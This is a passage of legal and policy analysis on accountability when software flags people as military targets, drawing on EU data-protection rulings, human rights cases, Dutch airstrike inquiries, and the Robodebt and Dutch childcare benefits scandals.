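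An officer who receives a name without any indication of how often the program is wrong is in a similar position to the soldiers in *McCann*. That case concerned a police-style operation in peacetime, however, and the Court has not said how far it would apply the same scrutiny in combat.

The Human Rights Law Centre, which intervened in the Ukraine case, argued that a mistaken attack should count as a violation of the right to life if those in charge relied on unverified information, but not if they had taken all feasible measures to verify the target. It also suggested that the Court could request records of targeting decisions and draw adverse inferences from a refusal to cooperate. The Court summarised these proposals without adopting them as a general rule.

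The same judgment dealt with a machine's mistaken label. In July 2014 a Russian-made Buk missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. The Dutch government told the Court that the launcher's radar, when used without the rest of its system, could recognise only its own side's military aircraft as a "friend" and identified everything else, including airliners, as a "foe".

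The Court held Russia responsible for the unlawful launch and for failing to reduce the danger to civilian aircraft. It did not treat the radar's classification as a decision, and did not need to, because the failure to take precautions was enough. An attack that relies on a crude classification can therefore violate the right to life even without a rule on automated decisions, but only because the state failed to reduce the risk.

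### Investigating deaths

The right to life also obliges states to investigate killings that may have been unlawful. The UN Committee expects investigators to establish why the state targeted particular people, on what legal basis, and what procedures its forces used before, during and after the attack. This duty implies that an army should keep the data behind each target nomination and a record of the officer's response, since investigators would struggle to answer these questions without them.

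Abdul Hanan lost two sons, aged 12 and 8, in the Kunduz strike. He complained to the European Court of Human Rights only about Germany's investigation, and in *Case of Hanan v. Germany* (2021) the court found no violation.

The Court did hold that Germany had a duty to investigate because of "special features" of the case. Germany had exclusive jurisdiction over serious crimes by its troops, both the law of war and German law required an investigation, and Afghan authorities were legally unable to start one. Just Security's *Kunduz Airstrike Before European Court of Human Rights* describes the duty as "detachable", because it can bind a state even when the death occurred outside its jurisdiction. A state may therefore have to investigate a strike that the Court could not judge.

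Commentators disagreed with parts of the outcome. Verfassungsblog's *Tailoring the Jurisdiction of the ECHR* (2021) argues that the link to Germany was clear but that the finding of an adequate German investigation was unconvincing. Colonel Klein, who had ordered the strike, took part in some of the early interviews.

The German prosecutors examined the calls to the informant, questioned Klein and others who had been in the command centre, watched the aircraft's video and considered whether the informant had been reliable before. If a program had supplied the information, they would have needed its past error rate, the data it had used and a record of what the officer saw.

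Better records might not have changed the result, because the offence required intent to cause disproportionate harm, which the prosecutors did not find in Klein. An officer who approves a name because he trusts the program also lacks that intent, perhaps more clearly than one who studied the evidence and had doubts. Prosecutors can therefore clear the officer without deciding whether his approval was nominal.

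The prosecutors also regarded any breach of the NATO force's own rules of engagement as irrelevant to whether the strike was lawful, because those rules were stricter than international law. If an army voluntarily required its officers to review every nomination carefully, its prosecutors could treat a breach of that requirement the same way.

### Privacy and the data behind a nomination

Article 8 of the Convention and Article 17 of the Covenant protect the right to privacy, and the Convention's protection continues during war, at least in occupied territory. In the 2025 judgment, the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia's "filtration" (screening) of Ukrainian civilians unjustifiably interfered with this right.

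The Court has also examined how intelligence agencies pick people out of large collections of data. In *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* (2021), it accepted that states may intercept communications in bulk, but found Britain's safeguards inadequate. For example, analysts could use search terms linked to an identifiable person without prior internal authorisation. The authorisation the Court called for resembles a review of each name, but it applies before a search rather than an attack.

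The right to privacy may also protect people abroad more easily than the right to life does. In *Wieder and Guarnieri v. the United Kingdom* (2023), the Court allowed two people living outside Britain to complain about British surveillance, because the interference with their privacy took place in Britain, where the agencies intercepted, searched and used the communications. A European army that analysed a suspect's calls at a headquarters on its own territory might have to justify the analysis under the Convention, even if the Convention did not cover the strike that followed. It is less clear whether the Convention would apply if a unit in the field collected and analysed the calls itself.

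In wartime, the right to privacy is a weaker protection than the right to life. Both the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights let a state derogate from privacy in a public emergency, as far as the situation strictly requires. The Covenant allows no derogation from the ban on arbitrary killing, and the Convention allows derogation from the right to life only for deaths that result from lawful acts of war.

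## Who decides when one body scores and another strikes?

Commanders often approve strikes on targets that someone else found. An intelligence unit, a software company or an allied state may have picked out a man and sent his name with a recommendation. In the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice treated a credit agency's score as a decision in its own right because lenders drew strongly on it. If the same reasoning applied to armed forces, the body that flags a man would have to answer for doing so, even though someone else orders the strike.

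### Neither body can explain the flag

SCHUFA argued that it only sent information. An intelligence unit could say the same of its target list, and a commander, like a bank, could not explain a score that others had calculated. The gap in legal protection that the CJEU saw would therefore arise in targeting too.

In targeting, the size of the gap depends on who produced the flag. If the intelligence unit and the commander serve the same state, a court or a minister can question both. A software company may plead trade secrecy, as SCHUFA did. The gap is widest with an allied state, because the commander's government may know the reasons for a flag and still be unable to disclose them. The third-party rule bars a state from passing on another state's intelligence without that state's permission. According to *Challenges of Intelligence Sharing in Targeting Operations* (Articles of War, 2023),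 written by two Dutch military lawyers, a court in The Hague relied on this rule when it held that the Netherlands could not publish its partners' intelligence about air strikes in Iraq.

Civilian officials use the same defence. Between 2015 and 2020 the British Home Office sorted visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and officers gave some groups more scrutiny than others. When two organisations challenged the tool, the Home Office replied that it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them", according to *When is a decision automated*. The Home Office agreed to stop using the tool in August 2020, before any court had ruled on that claim.

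### Two Dutch air strikes

From 2014, Dutch F-16s took part in the American-led air campaign against Islamic State. A multinational team in Qatar identified and analysed targets, and Dutch officers made their own legal assessment of each target the coalition asked them to attack. But the two Dutch lawyers report that states outside the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) often received only a restricted package of information. France checked these packages against its own intelligence, but the Netherlands could not and had to rely on the coalition.

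On the night of 2 June 2015, Dutch aircraft bombed a car-bomb factory in the Iraqi city of Hawija, and at least 70 civilians died. An independent committee led by Winnie Sorgdrager, the Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija, gave its report on the strike to the Netherlands Ministry of Defence (2025) in January 2025. According to PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, the committee found that the Netherlands had too little access to the intelligence behind the strike, but could and should have known that many displaced people lived in the area. After studying later footage of the damage, the committee kept its main conclusion that the Netherlands had lacked intelligence and had knowingly taken risks.

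In September 2015 Dutch aircraft hit a family home in Mosul that had been mistaken for an Islamic State headquarters. Dutch investigators concluded in *Onderzoeksrapport ‘Mosul’* (2026) that the building was a legitimate target based on the information available at the time, which came from coalition partners and gave the Netherlands no reason to suspect that civilians were there. Part of the mistake was treating two adjoining buildings as one.

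Human analysts, not a recommendation program, appear to have produced both targets. Even so, the Mosul strike suggests that better review is not enough. A Dutch officer with authority, training and enough time could have read everything he received and still approved the same house. Only the people who had compiled the intelligence were in a position to judge the target better.

### An invented list of 200 names

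In a hypothetical case, an intelligence cell runs a program on data about 10,000 men in one district, and the program flags 200 of them. Commanders approve attacks on 190 of the 200. They also approve attacks on 4 of the other 9,800, all 4 reported by informants.

- **Flagged men:** 190 of 200 approved, or 95%.
- **Other men:** 4 of 9,800 approved, or about 0.04%.

A flagged man is therefore about 2,300 times as likely to be approved as an unflagged man, and 98% of approved names came from the list. This looks much like the German banks' response to low SCHUFA scores. A civilian court would probably suspect that the flag plays a determining role.

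But a good list and a careful review could produce the same figures. Suppose 194 of the 10,000 men are fighters, and the program flags 190 of them and ten other men by mistake. The officers check each name against drone footage and informants' reports that the program did not use. They remove the ten and add the four fighters the program missed. Their approval rates are then 95% for the men the program flagged and 0.04% for the rest.

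Now suppose only 100 of the flagged men are fighters, and the officers approve all the flagged men except ten whom no aircraft can reach. The rates are again 95% and 0.04%, but at least 90 of the 190 approved men are not fighters.

The rates show that flags and approvals coincide, but not that one causes the other. Besides a rate, the Court of Justice had the Wiesbaden judges' finding that the score normally determines whether and how a lender contracts with someone. In the military example, the figures are a good reason to require the cell and the commanders to show how they reached their results, but do not prove that the commanders depended on the flag.

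Several kinds of evidence would help to separate careful officers from those who merely follow the list:

- **The ten refusals:** Officers who struck out names because footage contradicted the flag were judging the men. Officers who struck them out because no aircraft was free were not.
- **Independent sources:** Officers who have only the cell's own data can hardly disagree with it. In one Dutch case, software estimated that a strike might damage a nearby structure, and the senior Dutch officer overruled it because he could see that obstacles would absorb the blast. He was right, though he was overruling a warning, which is not the kind of independence that protects civilians.
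- **A change of threshold:** If the cell loosens its criteria and flags 400 men instead of 200, careful officers should approve only as many more names as there are additional fighters on the list. If approvals jump to 380, the officers are probably following the list.
- **A blind test:** Officers could review a mixture of flagged and unflagged files without knowing which were which. If they still picked out about 190 of the flagged men, the evidence in the files would be persuading them. If they picked out 60, the flag itself would account for most of the approvals.

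The change of threshold is the easiest to study, because an army that keeps logs already has the data. The blind test gives the clearest answer, but only if the files contain enough information for anyone to judge. Finding that they do not would also be informative.

*Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026) reports a strict test from the legal scholar Sarra. A decision counts as solely automated unless the controller proves that a person intervened in that particular case in a way that would have changed the outcome. If this test is applied literally, even the careful officers fail it for the 190 men they approved, because their checks changed the outcome only in the ten refusals and four additions. It makes more sense to ask whether the check could have changed the outcome, which the blind test and the officers' sources would help to show.

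### Several automated steps in a row

Several programs may help produce a target list. One might match phones to their owners, another infer from calls who belongs to an armed group, and a third work out where each man sleeps. If these programs were right 95%, 90% and 95% of the time (again invented figures) and their errors were unrelated, all three would be right for only about 81% of the names. An officer who saw only the 90% for membership would think the case stronger than it is.

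Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, describe how such chains make Article 22 hard to apply. Early automated steps can rule out later outcomes no matter what the person at the end does. Careful review overall can also hide a group that gets none. An army might spend an hour reviewing each senior commander and a few seconds on each junior fighter, and still truthfully report that its officers review cases carefully on average.

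Binns and Veale also ask whether a decision is significant because of its possible effects on someone or only because of its actual effects. In the invented example, ten flagged men were never attacked. If only actual harm counted, flagging them would not have been a significant decision. But nobody knew at the time which strikes the officers would refuse, so a safeguard that has to operate before a strike must be based on the decision's possible effects.

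In a talk announced by CIPIL, a Cambridge research centre, Binns listed three typical roles for automated systems: supporting a decision, sorting cases for attention, and combining several human judgements. In the third role, five analysts might each grade a different piece of evidence about a man, and a program might add up the grades. An officer might then approve the total because "analysts have already looked at this", although each analyst judged only one piece of evidence and none judged the man.

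The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, reviewing Binns and Veale's article for Jotwell, thought the law's focus on the final decision was perhaps the most significant problem, because earlier steps shape the choices that the final decision-maker sees. Binns and Veale doubted that courts could resolve many realistic cases clearly and consistently. In SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the EU has since answered one of their questions, about which step counts as the decision, but only for a fairly simple chain with one score and one lender.

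For longer chains, Mike reads Article 22 cumulatively, so automated steps that seem minor on their own can together fall under it if their combined effect is significant. To limit this reading, he distinguishes between missing one opportunity and being assessed in a way that changes one's standing. A driver whom Uber's program passes over loses one ride, while a courier whom Deliveroo's program ranks lower has worse access to shifts from then on. Italy's data protection authority held that Deliveroo's ranking fell under Article 22.

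Mike does not write about armies, but flagging a man as a suspected fighter clearly changes his standing. The flag can affect how soldiers treat him at a checkpoint, whether they watch the people he has phoned, and whether the next program ranks him higher. He cannot undo the flag and normally does not know about it. On the cumulative reading, flagging him could therefore be a decision before anyone considers a strike.

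An army might argue that a flag that lapses after two days is more like Uber's temporary suspension of drivers for suspected fraud, which an Amsterdam court considered reversible and outside Article 22. That argument would be reasonable if the flag really lapsed, but it would fail if an ally had copied the name into its own system. Nor could the cell defend itself by saying that its analysts had written the criteria. The Italian authority rejected this defence in a case about the delivery company Foodinho, because setting a program's parameters is not the same as reviewing the individual cases it later handles.

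### Making the upstream body answer

Civilian law holds the scoring body responsible for its own conduct, whether or not the bank using its score did anything wrong. The duties fall on controllers, which may include a company that runs the program itself and chooses what counts as suspicious, but not one that writes a program, hands it over and never touches the data. Armed forces would have to copy this arrangement into their own rules.

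Under the international law of state responsibility, by contrast, a state that knowingly helps another to break international law is responsible for its help. Milanovic (2021) argues in *Intelligence Sharing in Multinational Military Operations* that states can be complicit by sharing or receiving intelligence. In his example, a state shares information despite knowing of a risk that its partner will use it to torture someone, and the information does contribute to the torture. A state could be in a similar position if it sent a target list to an ally that it knew attacked everyone on such lists without checking. Lawyers disagree about how much the helping state must know. That state may also face little legal risk in its own courts, as the Yemeni family found when it sued Germany over the Ramstein air base.

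Complicity also requires a wrongful act by someone else. If a commander reasonably relies on a false flag, the strike may be lawful, in which case the ally that supplied the flag has not assisted in anything unlawful. The two Dutch lawyers thought that the Hawija and Mosul attacks may have been lawful, which left them with ethical questions about the state that provided the intelligence. The SCHUFA ruling closes this kind of gap by applying the rules to the scoring body directly.

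The law of war may have an equivalent, because its duty to verify targets binds those who "plan" an attack as well as those who decide on it. A unit that nominates a man for attack arguably plans the attack, but one that only reports the location of a phone probably does not. If lawyers accepted this reading, a state that sent nominations to an ally would have to do everything feasible to verify them, even if the ally's commander acted in good faith.

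Human rights law regulates some transfers, regardless of how the recipient uses the data. The European Court of Human Rights requires states that share material from bulk interception to set out the conditions for sharing in law, ensure that the recipient has safeguards against abuse, and submit transfers to independent control. In 2021 it found that Sweden's rules fell short. But these safeguards are more about privacy than about whether a label is correct, and Milanovic notes that no court has applied them to intelligence sharing in armed conflict.

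Contracts could bind the software company where these rules may not. An army could require its supplier to report error rates for the region where it uses the program, announce every change to the model, keep logs and answer investigators' questions. This could work even if the company kept its code secret. But normally only the army can enforce the contract, and it has little reason to if it is happy with the software. A bad contract could even make matters worse by forbidding the army to reveal how the program works.

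Allies already use something similar to contract terms. According to the Dutch lawyers, states often attach caveats to the intelligence they share, to prevent unlawful or unethical use. They could also warn how often names from the same source had proved wrong, without having to reveal who the informant was or how the program worked.

### The usual division between intelligence and command

Armed forces have long separated the people who gather intelligence from those who command. This makes sense because the work needs different skills, secrecy protects informants, and a commander who picked his own evidence might find what he wanted to find. Milanovic calls intelligence sharing indispensable to modern coalition warfare. If a report counted as a decision whenever a commander relied on it heavily, a scout who reported a tank column would be treated as having decided to attack it.

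The scout is a poor comparison for a program that flags people. He reports what he saw, and the commander can ask how far away the tanks were and whether he saw their markings. A flag is a conclusion about a person, and if the commander receives only a name and a score, he has nobody to question. Where software only reports an observation, such as a vehicle on a road, the objection is much stronger.

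Under SCHUFA's reasoning, one body could still score and another strike. The credit agency still scores consumers and the banks still decide whether to lend, but the agency now has duties of its own. It also does not matter that armies did not divide the work to evade a rule. Credit agencies were not created to evade Article 22 either, and the Court was concerned with the effect of the arrangement rather than its motive.

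The harder problem is that an ally may refuse to share error rates and underlying evidence. A small state that insists on them might receive less intelligence, and a partner that asks fewer questions might carry out the strikes instead. Just Security reported that the Dutch defence minister accepted all of the Sorgdrager committee's recommendations, and its analysts saw lessons in the report for the whole coalition, particularly on sharing intelligence. But the minister can change only what information Dutch officers ask for and which targets they refuse to bomb without it.

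## What went wrong in Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Welfare agencies have flagged far more people than their staff could check, and an army with targeting software could do the same. The two best-known cases are Robodebt, an Australian debt recovery scheme, and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Official inquiries questioned the people who ran both schemes and read their internal papers. Outsiders seldom get such access to a military target list.

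### How averaging created false debts

Income support in Australia depends on what a person earns each fortnight, which recipients report as they go. The tax office also receives figures from employers, but these often cover a whole year. Under Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, a program spread the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights in the period it covered. The program then compared this assumed income with what the person had reported, as the Federal Court judge Beach (2026) describes in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*.

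Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job. She earns nothing for the next 13 fortnights, lives on benefits and reports all of this correctly.

1. Her employer reports A$13,000 for the year.
2. The program divides this by 26 and assumes that she earned A$500 in every fortnight.
3. For each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, it finds A$500 that she did not declare.
4. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 (a simplified rule), she appears to have received A$200 too much each fortnight, or A$2,600 in all.
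5. A 10% penalty brings the debt to A$2,860.

Robodebt's income averaging could produce a debt for someone who owed nothing. Averaging is reliable only for people whose pay hardly varies, and many people on benefits have irregular work. *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, published in The Conversation by an expert who wrote a report for the later inquiry, explains that averaging suits students especially badly because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

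### Who checked the Australian debts

For years before Robodebt, the Department of Human Services had compared its records with tax data. This produced about 300,000 discrepancies a year, and staff investigated the 20,000 or so that looked most serious, according to the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman's report, *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017). Officers did not treat a discrepancy as proof of a debt. They read the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, required the employer to supply pay details.

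The department planned about 783,000 interventions for 2016–17, which would have taken 39 years at the old rate. It could plan so many because it stopped asking employers for pay details and left recipients to supply them through a website. The inquiry's overview, reproduced in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), describes the aim as reducing, and preferably avoiding, human involvement at the department's end.

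Recipients had to account for pay from up to five years earlier, although the department had advised people on its website to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had since closed. The department left the compliance team's telephone number off its letters to make people respond online.

Many people never responded to the department's letters, some of which went to old addresses. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of recipients got in touch. If someone did not reply, the program averaged their income and the department claimed the resulting debt. Other people correctly confirmed their annual income without knowing that the program would then average it. By 27 January 2017 the department had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

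According to Beach, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people over the whole scheme. It recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them, partly by reducing their benefits and taking their tax refunds.

### Warnings that did not stop the scheme

Government lawyers warned in 2014 that income averaging might not be consistent with social security law, but the proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging. Complaints surged in late 2016, and the Ombudsman investigated. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available to DHS" (the Department of Human Services).

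That conclusion resembles the reasonable-commander standard, but it did not account for the department having given up its best way of getting better information. An investigator who forgot the duty to verify targets could clear a commander in the same way.

Glenn also rejected claims that the system had an error rate of 20%. In about 20% of cases the department raised no debt after contact with the recipient, a rate similar to that of the old manual process. But this figure could only include people who had managed to explain themselves, so a debt raised against someone who never opened the letter counted as correct.

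The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation and that another had misled officials preparing the Cabinet proposal. It found no corrupt conduct by the four other people it investigated.

A Senate committee also asked the department to go back to manual checks and actual fortnightly earnings (Parliament of Australia, *Conclusions and recommendations*). Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears challenges to government decisions, set aside debts because averaging alone could not prove them. The department corrected those cases but continued to average other recipients' income. The tribunal did not publish these first-level decisions, so other recipients could hardly rely on them. The government did not stop raising debts by averaging alone until November 2019, shortly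 before it settled a Federal Court case.

### Findings and compensation in Australia

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Among its 57 recommendations, it asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated services and a body with the power to audit them. It also wanted people to have a clear path to review when agencies automate decisions, and independent experts to be able to examine the algorithms. Danielle Citron had proposed similar measures for American agencies fifteen years earlier.

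A first settlement paid about A$112 million to the people affected, on top of refunds. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved up to A$475 million more, because the royal commission had uncovered evidence of what officials knew. About 125,000 people have registered for a share, according to SBS. Most can either take a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750 or have their losses assessed individually, but those claiming A$1,000 must show that they suffered a loss. Beach expected the fixed payments to be complete by February 2027 and the rest by the end of July 2028, almost nine years after the scheme ended.

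### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Working parents in the Netherlands can claim a benefit towards the cost of childcare. The tax authority pays it in advance and settles the exact amount later. In 2013, news that gangs had used Bulgarian migrants to defraud the benefits system led politicians to demand tougher action against fraud. Parents then came under two kinds of suspicion.

The first came from a risk classification model that scored applications. Officials reviewed those with the highest scores by hand. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, although foreigners living lawfully in the country could also claim the benefit. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

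Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the reviewing officials received no information about why the model had given an application a high score. They could ask the parents for more documents, but could not tell whether the score reflected a suspicious claim or a foreign passport.

The second kind of suspicion came from people. When a fraud team suspected a childcare agency, the tax authority could stop benefits for all the parents who used it before investigating them individually, as it did to about 300 families in one 2014 case. The parliamentary inquiry heard that officials assumed 80% of the parents in such cases were at fault and 20% were innocent. Software was therefore only part of the cause, though officials treated a connection to a suspect agency much as they treated a high score.

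A small mistake could then ruin a family. If a parent could not prove she had paid her full share of the childcare costs, the authority reclaimed the whole year's benefit, so a missing receipt for €500 could create a debt of €10,000. The authority also refused payment plans to parents it accused of intent or gross negligence. In 2017 one of its own legal advisers warned that it had acted wrongly in the 2014 case and should compensate the parents, but it did not follow the advice.

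The parliamentary committee reported in December 2020 that parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice. It blamed the tax authority and ministers, but also parliament, which had passed the harsh law, and the administrative courts, which had upheld it. The government resigned the following month.

The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021 for its use of nationality data. In April 2022 it added €3.7 million for a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters, which listed more than 270,000 people. Staff had instructions to judge the risk of fraud partly by nationality and appearance. The regulator based both fines on more general rules than Article 22, such as the need for a legal basis and accurate data, so it did not have to decide whether the human review was meaningful.

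Early estimates put the number of affected parents at about 26,000. Nearly 70,000 later applied for redress, and by 2025 the government had recognised roughly 40,000 as victims. Each is entitled to at least €30,000, but in 2025 many were still waiting for an assessment of their actual losses. *When is a decision automated* says the accusations led to more than a thousand children being placed in care. Statistics Netherlands, which counted the children, did not establish that the benefit debts were the cause.

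### What a reviewer could have changed

In Robodebt, a person who did not reply could receive a debt without any official looking at their file. The royal commission wrote that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm, as quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. The obvious remedy would be to put an officer back at the end of the process.

The scheme's first year is evidence against that remedy. From July 2015 the department's staff handled about 100,000 discrepancies by hand, using the method that the software later automated. When someone did not answer, they relied on the tax data. An officer can work out what a person earned in a particular fortnight within minutes from payslips, but cannot do so from an annual total. Giving up the employers' records weakened the department's decisions at least as much as removing the officers did.

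The Dutch case is closer than Robodebt to a command post where officers approve target nominations. An official handled each high-scoring application, so formally a person made the decision. But the official did not know the reasons for the score, worked for an office that expected fraud, and applied a law that the tax authority read as leaving no room for leniency. Under the civilian test, the official lacked the information, and arguably the power, to reach a different result.

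Staff objections did not help much either, because the power to correct one file does not include the power to change the rule applied to all of them. An Australian compliance officer wrote to the head of her department in early 2017 to explain how Robodebt was producing wrong debts, but the scheme ran for almost three more years.

### The British visa tool

The Home Office's visa-streaming tool also left the decision to officials. The public learned of it only when the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and the legal group Foxglove challenged it in 2020. *When is a decision automated* notes that the algorithm's full details remain unknown.

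The challengers argued that past refusals helped determine which nationalities the Home Office treated as risky. If so, the tool could confirm its own ratings. If applicants from two countries are equally honest, but officers spend twice as long on applicants from one, the officers will probably find more reasons to refuse those applicants, and the refusals will then appear to justify the extra scrutiny.

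### What carries over to targeting

In Australia, software reduced the work of flagging people but not the work of checking them. The department responded by treating an unexplained discrepancy as proof of a debt. An army with more target nominations than its analysts can check could similarly start treating a score above the threshold as an identification.

The extra cases were probably weaker as well. The royal commission thought the 20,000 files reviewed each year under the old system had already yielded most of the recoverable money, because staff had chosen the most likely overpayments. An army's evidence could weaken in the same way if it attacked the best-documented commanders first and then lowered the threshold to keep its list full. The error rate measured on the early names would then be lower than the rate for the later ones.

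Officials also had a reason to keep the number of debts high. The government expected its package of welfare measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. A commander who has to produce a set number of targets each day is under similar pressure.

Both welfare systems presumed guilt. The Australian department treated silence as confirming the debt, and Dutch officials assumed from the start that most of the parents were at fault. Additional Protocol I requires the opposite presumption in war, where attackers must treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. That rule protects a man only if someone doubts that he is a fighter, and a reviewer who has heard that the list is mostly right is less likely to doubt it. The man cannot reply, whereas about 40% of the Australians in the pilots did.

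News of mistakes was also slow to reach the people who could have fixed the system. If an army records everyone it kills as a fighter unless someone proves otherwise, its error rate will look low for the same reason Robodebt's did. Training the program on those records may then build in the circularity that the challengers saw in the British tool.

### Where the comparison fails

Unlike a military strike, a debt can be reversed, but some of the harm from Robodebt was irreversible. Beach refers to many documented cases of people whose deaths were connected with a Robodebt, and the new settlement covers bereaved relatives who became mentally ill as a result.

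Welfare recipients could also complain and go to court. In the three months to January 2017, the Ombudsman received 241 complaints about the new system, and newspapers reported many cases of people with demonstrably wrong debts. Yet Robodebt lasted until late 2019, and the highest Dutch court for benefits cases accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October of that year. Military targeting has fewer such controls, and they mostly operate after the strike. This strengthens the case for checks beforehand, but also makes the civilian remedies harder to copy.

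Other differences favour the armed forces. An officer facing an imminent attack may have good reason to act on poor information, but the Australian department had none, because nobody was in danger while it waited for an employer's reply. Welfare fraud was also minuscule on the evidence before the royal commission, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), whereas an army at war has real enemies to find. If most of the people on its list are fighters, assuming that each of them is will produce fewer mistakes, but the army has to establish the proportion of fighters independently of the list.

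Robodebt's income averaging was also an unusually bad method, and anyone with payslips could show that it was wrong. A well-tested targeting program might do much better, but thorough testing cannot be assumed, since the department rolled out Robodebt's online system without properly evaluating its pilot. Errors in a targeting program would be harder to expose, because an army has nothing as reliable as a payslip to check the results against.

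Governments hold inquiries into schemes that have failed badly, so these two scandals cannot show how often mass flagging goes wrong. In the EU's airline passenger checks, reviewers discarded most of the automated matches, which suggests that human review can sometimes work even when there are many flags.

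## Can a person marked as a target contest it?

Contestation is an affected person's ability to learn of a decision, answer it and have it changed. The safeguards in Article 22 of the GDPR rely on it, but targeting largely removes it. Many people who received Robodebt letters could answer them with payslips, whereas a person on a military target list is not notified.

### What a refused customer can do

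If a program refuses someone a loan, she has the rights to human intervention, to express a view and to contest the decision. She can ask a bank employee to look at her case, mention her new job and ask the bank to change its answer, but she first needs to know why the program turned her down.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the European Court of Justice clarified how much a person may learn about an automated decision that affects her. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known as CK because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her a poor risk. In 2019 an Austrian court found that the agency had not explained the assessment properly. The agency gave her no further information, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that she had been told enough. Yet the information she had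 received suggested that her credit was very good.

The Court of Justice held in February 2025 that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and why it produced its result. The explanation is mainly meant to let them express their view and contest the decision. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because people could not easily understand them. It may be enough to tell them to what extent different data would have changed the result.

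Dun & Bradstreet had pleaded trade secrecy. The Court ruled that a company cannot decide for itself whether trade secrecy justifies withholding information. It must give the disputed information to a regulator or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, and the Court found such a blanket rule incompatible with the GDPR. Mike warns that partial disclosure may still leave people unable to check a result for bias or error.

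### What survives when nobody can warn the target

An explanation that satisfied CK would help a fighter to hide. If he learned that changing phones had raised his score, he would stop changing them. Sweden's data protection authority expects even more detail. According to Mike, it fined the payment company Klarna in 2022 over a privacy notice that listed types of data but did not explain which circumstances always led to a refusal. No army at war could publish the circumstances that always lead to a person being marked as a target.

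The right to human intervention carries over best to military targeting, because an army can review every nomination without waiting for a request. A target cannot exercise the rights to express a view and to contest the decision before a strike, because both require him to take part. The right to an explanation can carry over if the army gives the explanation to a judge or an inspector, as a company must with its trade secrets. But the judge in CK's case reads the secret to decide how much of it CK may see. A target may see none of the explanation, so a judge's review protects him only if the judge can also reject the nomination.

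EU law already allows countries to restrict these rights for defence or national security without telling the people affected, if telling them would defeat the purpose of the restriction.

### Reasons after the measure

Sanctions on terrorist suspects raise a similar problem with less at stake. In October 2001 a UN committee listed Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as an associate of Osama bin Laden. The EU froze his assets without warning, so that he could not move his money first.

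In *ECJ Decision in Kadi* (2008), the European Court of Justice accepted that an asset freeze depends on surprise, so the authorities did not have to give Kadi reasons or hear him before they first listed him. They did have to give him the reasons, as far as they could, when they listed him or as soon as possible afterwards, so that he could decide whether to sue and a court could review the listing. Security might justify withholding some evidence, but it did not exempt the listing from review. The Council lost because it had shown its evidence to neither Kadi nor the Court in seven years.

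The UN had its own procedure for reconsidering listed names, but the Court did not accept it as a substitute for judicial review. Each member of the UN committee had a veto, and a listed person could not argue his own case or demand to see the evidence.

The EU listed Kadi again, and he won a second case in 2010. The European Court of Justice's *Sheikh Yassin Abdullah Kadi ECJ Judgment* (2013) dismisses the appeals that the Commission, the Council and the United Kingdom then brought. By the time of that judgment, the UN had removed him from its list. Contesting the listings worked for him, but it took more than a decade.

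This solution does not work when the target is killed, for two reasons. First, a freeze needs surprise only until the bank blocks the account, so the owner can contest it the next day. A planned strike needs surprise until the weapon lands, so the target cannot be given the reasons while he is alive to contest them. Second, the Court treated the freeze as a temporary measure, which an authority can lift if it froze the wrong account, while a killing is permanent.

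EU judges also treat a first asset freeze differently from a later decision to continue it, according to a case summary on the legal research site Lexploria. That distinction does not help a target either, because an army that renews his listing every month needs the same secrecy each time.

The *Kadi* approach would suit cases where the flagged person is left alive, such as detention or a travel ban. An army that detained a man because of a score could give him at least a summary of the reasons within days. If his answer showed that the score was wrong, the army could also take him off its target list.

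### The father who sued before the strike

Anwar al-Aulaqi was an American-born Muslim cleric living in hiding in Yemen. US officials accused him of helping al-Qaeda's branch there plan attacks, and in 2010 newspapers reported that he was on lists of people the US military and the CIA could kill. His father, Nasser, sued in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that August (*Al-Aulaqi v. Obama*, 2010). He asked the court to forbid the killing unless his son posed a concrete, specific and imminent threat that only lethal force could stop. He also wanted the government to disclose its criteria for targeting citizens.

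Judge John Bates dismissed the case in December 2010, mainly because Nasser was the wrong person to bring it. A parent had no constitutional claim of his own over the killing of an adult son. Nasser could sue on his son's behalf only by showing that the son could not sue for himself and that the suit reflected the son's wishes. Bates found that he had shown neither. The son could present himself peacefully at the US embassy in Yemen, and the government had said that it could not lawfully use lethal force against him if he did. Bates also held that at least some of the issues were political questions, which American courts leave to the elected branches.

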